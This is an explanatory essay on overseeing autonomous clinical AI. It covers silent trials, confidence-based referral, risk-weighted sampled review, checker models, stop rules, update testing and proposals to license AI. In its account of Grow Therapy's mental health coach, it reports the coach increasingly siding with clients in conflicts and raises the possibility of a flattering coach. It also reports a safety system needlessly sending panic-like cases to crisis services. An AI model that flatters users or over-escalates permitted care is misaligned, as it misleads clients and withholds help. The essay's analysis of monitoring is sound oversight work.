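In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases, but nobody who treats the patients sees its output. Clinicians decide as usual, and evaluators later compare the AI's stored answers with what they can find out about each patient. The trial can reveal, without putting patients at risk, faults that tests on stored cases miss, such as a missing data feed or a record the system cannot open.

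*The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes an AI that predicts which infants with swollen kidneys have a blockage. In development, it gave an infant with a blockage a higher score than an infant without one 90 percent of the time. In the silent trial this fell to 50 percent, no better than chance. The trial data differed from the development data in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the figure was 85 to 91 percent on two further sets of silent-trial data.

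A hospital that doesn't test an AI tool on its own patients relies on the vendor's figures. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis warning system from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, on patients at the University of Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

In a silent trial, nobody acts on the AI's answers, so the trial cannot show whether acting on them would have helped or harmed patients. Silent trials also work much better for an AI that reads records than for one that interviews patients, because an interview requires the AI to interact with the patient. For a system like Doctronic's, the closest equivalent is to let it talk to patients while a physician decides each renewal without seeing its recommendation.

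### Referring uncertain cases to physicians

Letting an AI act alone on easy cases and refer the others to a physician can be more accurate than relying on either alone, if the AI refers the right cases. To choose which cases to refer, a hospital could measure how often the AI and its physicians are wrong at each level of the AI's confidence, then refer cases at the levels where physicians are wrong less often.

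| AI's confidence | Share of cases | AI wrong | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 1% | 4% |
| Middle | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| Low | 5% | 30% | 12% |

The AI alone is wrong in 3.5 percent of all cases and physicians alone in 4.7 percent. If physicians decide only the low-confidence cases, the error rate is 2.6 percent. If they also decide the medium-confidence cases, it falls to 2.3 percent, but their workload quadruples.

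CoDoC, a system that Google researchers and others published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, automatically finds the AI confidence scores at which the clinician is the safer choice. It learns these from past cases with a known diagnosis, using only the AI's score and the clinician's opinion. On British mammograms, it produced 25 percent fewer false alarms than the usual two-reader process without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66 percent. These results come from a simulation on old cases, using AI that reads images and gives a numerical score.

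Later systems use referral in live care, including the X-ray software that reports only normal images and Utah's renewal pilot, where the AI escalated 28 percent of requests. An LLM can also state how confident it is, but a clinic would have to check that it is calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 95 percent of the cases where it reports 95 percent confidence. In a survey reported in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), clinicians rejected autonomous prescribing by uncalibrated systems and were willing to accept more liability themselves when the AI communicated its uncertainty. The survey measures what clinicians would accept, which may differ from what is safe.

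Referral based on confidence fails when the AI is confident and wrong. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, argues that a safe system must recognize when a patient's kidneys have worsened or another doctor has added a drug. The software in the lisinopril example had no sign of the new drug, so it would have put the woman in the high-confidence group. A fixed rule, such as referring every patient with an unread document in her file, could have helped.

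### The arithmetic of sampled review

Suppose 0.5 percent of an AI's outputs are seriously wrong, so 1,000 outputs contain five serious errors on average. If physicians review a random 100, the chance that at least one serious error is among them is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

If reviewers check all 1,000, their chance of finding at least one error is over 99 percent. Reviewers who miss half of the errors have about a 22 percent chance with the sample and a 92 percent chance with the full set.

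Reviewing a random sample is therefore a slow way to detect serious errors. At 100 reviews a week, these reviewers would need about 12 weeks for a 95 percent chance of finding even one. Sampling is even worse at protecting patients, because 90 percent of them are outside the sample.

Choosing cases by risk changes this considerably. Suppose the clinic can identify 100 outputs that contain four of the five expected errors, perhaps because those patients take several interacting drugs. Suppose also, as in the table, that reviewers miss half of the serious errors and introduce errors into 3 percent of correct outputs.

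| Outputs reviewed, of 1,000 | Chance that a serious error is among them | Chance of catching at least one | Serious errors caught, on average | Correct outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 39% | 22% | 0.25 | 3 |
| The 100 riskiest | 98% | 87% | 2 | 3 |
| 80 of the riskiest and 20 others at random | 96% | 80% | 1.6 | 3 |
| All 1,000 | Over 99% | 92% | 2.5 | 30 |

Reviewing the riskiest 100 outputs catches four-fifths as many serious errors as reviewing everything, for a tenth of the work. It also spoils far fewer correct outputs. Reviewing everything is worthwhile only if a caught error would have done at least 12 times as much harm as a spoiled output does, compared with about 1.4 times for the riskiest 100. These benefits require physicians to review the outputs before they take effect.

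Reviewing only the cases that look riskiest loses its advantage if the clinic misjudges which cases are risky. Suppose 1,000 cases contain five errors, all among the 900 that look safe. Reviewing the other 100 will find none of them. A clinic that expects every error to look risky will have no reason to check the 900, so it won't discover its mistake.

The 20 randomly chosen cases each week protect against this, but slowly. Twenty clean cases provide almost no evidence about the other 900, but 1,000 clean cases over 50 weeks would be enough to rule out a serious error rate above about 0.3 percent, if reviewers recognized every error. The clinic also has to weight its results, because about 3 percent of the reviewed outputs in the mixed sample contain a serious error, six times the true overall rate.

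### A second AI as the checker

A second AI can read every output within seconds and pass the doubtful ones to a physician. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain five serious errors, and the second AI flags four of them along with 5 percent of the correct outputs. The physician then reviews about 54 cases, and about 7.4 percent of them contain a serious error, compared with 0.5 percent of all outputs. That rate is above the illustrative physician's break-even of 5.7 percent, so her review again removes more errors than it adds.

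If the checker makes most of the same mistakes as the first AI and flags only 30 percent of the errors, the error rate among flagged cases is about 2.9 percent, and the physician's review adds more errors than it removes. In the NOHARM study, review by a different model improved advice more than self-review did. This is a reason to buy the checker from another company, although different models still often give the same wrong answers.

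Giving the checker different information may help more than using a different model. If a patient's drug list omits spironolactone, two excellent LLMs that read the list will both approve lisinopril. An ordinary interaction checker connected to pharmacy records would find the spironolactone, even though it cannot reason.

### 350,000 mental health conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company with a network of more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, combines several of these methods to oversee an AI coach that clients can talk to between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of oversight across 352,649 conversations in ten months.

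The preventive layer limits the coach to skills practice and reflection, and bars it from diagnosing, recommending drugs, changing treatment or handling a crisis. Before release, the company tests the coach on simulated conversations that gradually become dangerous. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only later reveals that he is taking extra doses of his medication.

During a conversation, a separate LLM checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence at home. If the danger looks serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

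Afterwards, another LLM scores every conversation, and psychologists and social workers read a selection. They prioritize safety events, read a larger share of low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of unflagged conversations.

Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. They also found that the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, and that the coach was increasingly siding with clients in conflicts with other people. The company adjusted the safety thresholds and shortened the coach's memory of earlier conversation, and both problems had lessened in later evaluations.

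The fourfold difference shows that the automated scores help clinicians choose what to read, but the scores may still miss most poor conversations, depending on how many the system flags. Flagging 10 percent of conversations would catch only about 31 percent of the poor ones, and flagging 20 percent would catch half. Scult and colleagues do not report what share the system flagged, or how many dangerous messages the safety LLM missed.

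The study reports that by the end of the conversation, clients used more positive or hopeful language in about 62 percent of conversations and expressed more motivation or readiness to act in about 65 percent. An LLM made both judgments, and there was no comparison group. A coach that flatters people might also cheer them up. The study did not measure whether clients' mental health improved or how routine review would have performed.

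Three of the five people who wrote it work for Grow Therapy, one advises the company, and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They argue that clinicians who must read every conversation will stop noticing rare dangers, which fits the evidence on automation bias. But their results give stronger support for using sampled review to find and fix recurring faults than for using it to protect each client.

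### Monitoring outcomes and deciding when to stop

Outcome monitoring tracks what happens to patients, so it can find errors that neither the AI nor its reviewers recognize. A stop rule specifies in advance which results will require suspending the system. Without one, people who depend on the system can explain away bad results each month.

Suppose a clinic network's AI renews 5,000 lisinopril prescriptions a month, and five patients a month would normally go to hospital with high potassium. The network could suspend the AI in any month with 11 or more such admissions. If the system is safe and admissions vary only by chance, this rule would wrongly suspend it about once every six years. If a fault doubled the true rate to ten a month, the rule would have a 42 percent chance of detecting it each month. Detection would take about 2.4 months on average, during which there would be about 12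 additional admissions. A threshold of nine would detect the doubling sooner, with a 67 percent chance each month, but would wrongly suspend a safe system about every 15 months.

The network also has to find out about the hospital admissions. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* cites an FDA estimate that only 0.5 percent of medical device incidents are reported. At that rate, a fault that harmed 200 patients would produce about one report, which could take months to process. The network should therefore link renewals to hospital records, or phone a sample of patients as the Kenyan researchers did.

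Patient outcomes become known too late to protect the first patients, and for diseases such as cancer they can take years. Some warning signs appear sooner, such as a change in how often the AI refers requests to a physician. If that share drops from its usual 28 percent to 15 percent in a week, the AI may have stopped recognizing doubtful cases, and the clinic can investigate the same day.

### Testing again after every update

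An update can make earlier evidence obsolete, but repeating every trial after each update would leave patients with old software for years. A 2022 US law lets the FDA approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. The developer submits a predetermined change control plan, which FDA guidance from December 2024 divides into three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A change that follows the approved plan needs no new application.

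For example, a plan for the diabetic eye test might let the company retrain it for a new camera if the retrained version still detects at least 87 percent of cases in a set of images not used in training. Extending the test to glaucoma would change its purpose, so the company would normally have to apply again.

These plans work best when the developer can predict what will change. A new LLM may get better at most tasks but worse at one the protocol doesn't cover. Many LLM products are also outside device regulation, so they don't need a plan. And a clinical company may build on another company's LLM without controlling its updates.

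A hospital can test an update itself by running the old and new versions on last month's 10,000 requests. Physicians read only the cases where the answers differ, without knowing which version gave which answer. If 200 differ, the test takes a few days. Suppose the new version fixes 12 errors and introduces 9. It is slightly more accurate overall, but if all 9 new errors concern patients with kidney disease, the hospital should exclude those patients from the new version's use before installing it. The test cannot reveal cases where both versions give the same wrong answer.

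### Licensing AI like a clinician

Hospitals and developers could use any of these methods badly, so someone has to decide what counts as enough. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) raised the possibility of licensing AI instead of treating it only as a device. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in *JAMA* in April 2026. They argue in the opening, which Hodges (2026) reproduces in a post of the same title, that existing rules are poorly suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems.

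Bergman explained the plan to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams. It would then work under supervision, like a medical resident, while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases. After that, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting, which might, for example, let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.

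The licence would last one or two years. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would certify systems, and its certification would bind the states. Hospitals would still have to test each system on their own patients.

The exams would add little, since current models already score near the maximum on similar questions. People who pass have also shown for years that they can read a letter or ask a colleague for help, but an LLM can pass without being able to do either reliably. The supervised period is much more valuable, but it is a form of routine review. Physicians would need to make their own judgments before seeing the AI's recommendation, which they did not do in the Utah data. A licence of one or two years is also too long for software that changes every few months, unless each major update triggers a new test.

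*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), called the earlier proposal a "clever thought experiment" and raised several unresolved problems. Someone, probably a central regulator, would still have to test each model for its particular dangers before use. It was also unclear who would be liable and whether bodies like the medical boards could acquire the necessary expertise.

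The boards are now preparing for this role. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license American physicians, set up a group to draft guidance on clinical AI. The group would focus on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision, according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026). In December, Landi reported in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (2026) that the federation wanted physician-level standards for AI that delivers services such as diagnosis or prescription renewal.

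The recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them. The federation planned to invite public comment on a draft in December and hold a vote in April 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國醫學會攜手監管機構 啟動醫療AI法律責任與執照規範改制*).

"Physician-level" is a sensible starting point, but it has to be defined numerically. Physicians' rate of severe errors is seldom known, and an AI that repeats one mistake at a thousand clinics may need a stricter limit than a physician whose mistakes affect only her own patients. But a regulator can test an AI on thousands of cases and suspend it everywhere at once, which no medical board can do with physicians.

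### The objection that only people should hold licences

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI as a physician, a policy it set out in November 2026 in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution by a physician (Tyroch, 2026), had proposed going further in March. It asked the AMA to draft laws that would stop the federation from enabling independent licences for AI and forbid using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care.

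The AMA has a good argument because a medical licence does more than certify knowledge. It binds a person who has duties to her patients and answers to a board that can question and punish her. Patients who hear that an AI is "licensed" may believe someone with those duties is treating them. The AMA's John Whyte distinguishes automating medical tasks from automating the practice of medicine, according to 葉. He asked Axios whether people with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room.

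Bergman gives the example of a clinic without doctors, where an AI takes patients' histories and refers serious cases to a human. He argues that AI assistance can only help the physicians a place already has treat more patients, so it cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors. That is a good reason to look for a safe form of autonomous AI, but a shortage doesn't make any particular system safe.

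Other supporters of licensing question the profession's motives. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a Texas policy group, says rules must not protect the economic interests of "human incumbents". Physicians have such interests, as do AI companies. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider and let states pay for the AI's services. These interests don't show whether either side's proposal would protect patients.

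The practical disagreement is smaller than the dispute over the word "licence". Under the existing AMA policy that Tyroch reprints, a qualified physician should generally be able to intervene in medical decisions, "with few exceptions", and developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for their failures and carry insurance. In *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, Bruce (2026) describes an October AMA framework that takes that position. A regulator could therefore issue a limited permit to a named company, with a fixed scope and an expiry date, without calling the software a physician. Patients would then know which company to hold responsible, and the regulator could punish it.

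### A staged path away from routine review

According to *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a model should hold autonomy only as a limited permission that someone can withdraw. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends asking at each step what evidence justifies the next one and which errors are disproportionately dangerous. The following path applies these ideas to prescription renewals, starting after the system has passed a silent trial. The thresholds are illustrative, and each group of drugs would move along the path separately.

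| Stage | What physicians do | Evidence needed to move on | Signals to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine review | Approve every renewal, while independent specialists judge a random sample | No severe error in 3,000 consecutive requests, and measured catch and false override rates showing that review of low-risk cases does more harm than good | An unexplained severe error or a failed data feed: suspend the AI and repeat the silent trial |
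| Sampled review | Approve the riskiest renewals in advance and check a random share of the rest afterwards | A trial showing that severe harm without review stays within a margin fixed in advance, and outcome monitoring that reliably finds admissions | A severe error in a case rated low-risk, or a failed test after an update: return to routine review |
| Autonomous operation | Decide the cases that the AI refers and audit a small random sample | New evidence before the permit expires, and after each major update | Admissions above the stop threshold, a sudden fall in referrals, or patients outside the approved scope: return to routine review, or suspend the AI if the danger is immediate |

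Specialists should judge the 3,000 requests against each patient's complete record and the patient's own account of what they take. Even if the specialists found no errors, the severe error rate could still be 0.1 percent, or ten a month in a system that handles 10,000 renewals a month. That rate may be tolerable for allergy tablets while the clinic gathers more evidence, but not for blood thinners.

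The trial is the hardest requirement. It could need several hundred thousand patients, so clinics that use the same system would have to run it together. Utah's pilot instead advances based mainly on how many prescriptions physicians have reviewed and whether the state approves. This is quicker but provides much weaker evidence about harm. Some drugs might never justify the cost of a trial and could stay at sampled review indefinitely.

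A clinic that stops routine review also needs enough physicians to resume it if monitoring detects a problem. At two minutes each, reviewing 10,000 renewals a month takes about 333 hours, the full working time of roughly two physicians. Without those hours, the clinic could not resume review when needed, and patients might run out of tablets while it looked for help. It should therefore keep a reserve of physicians who still handle some renewals without the AI, and arrange in advance for pharmacies to supply a few days' tablets when the system stops.
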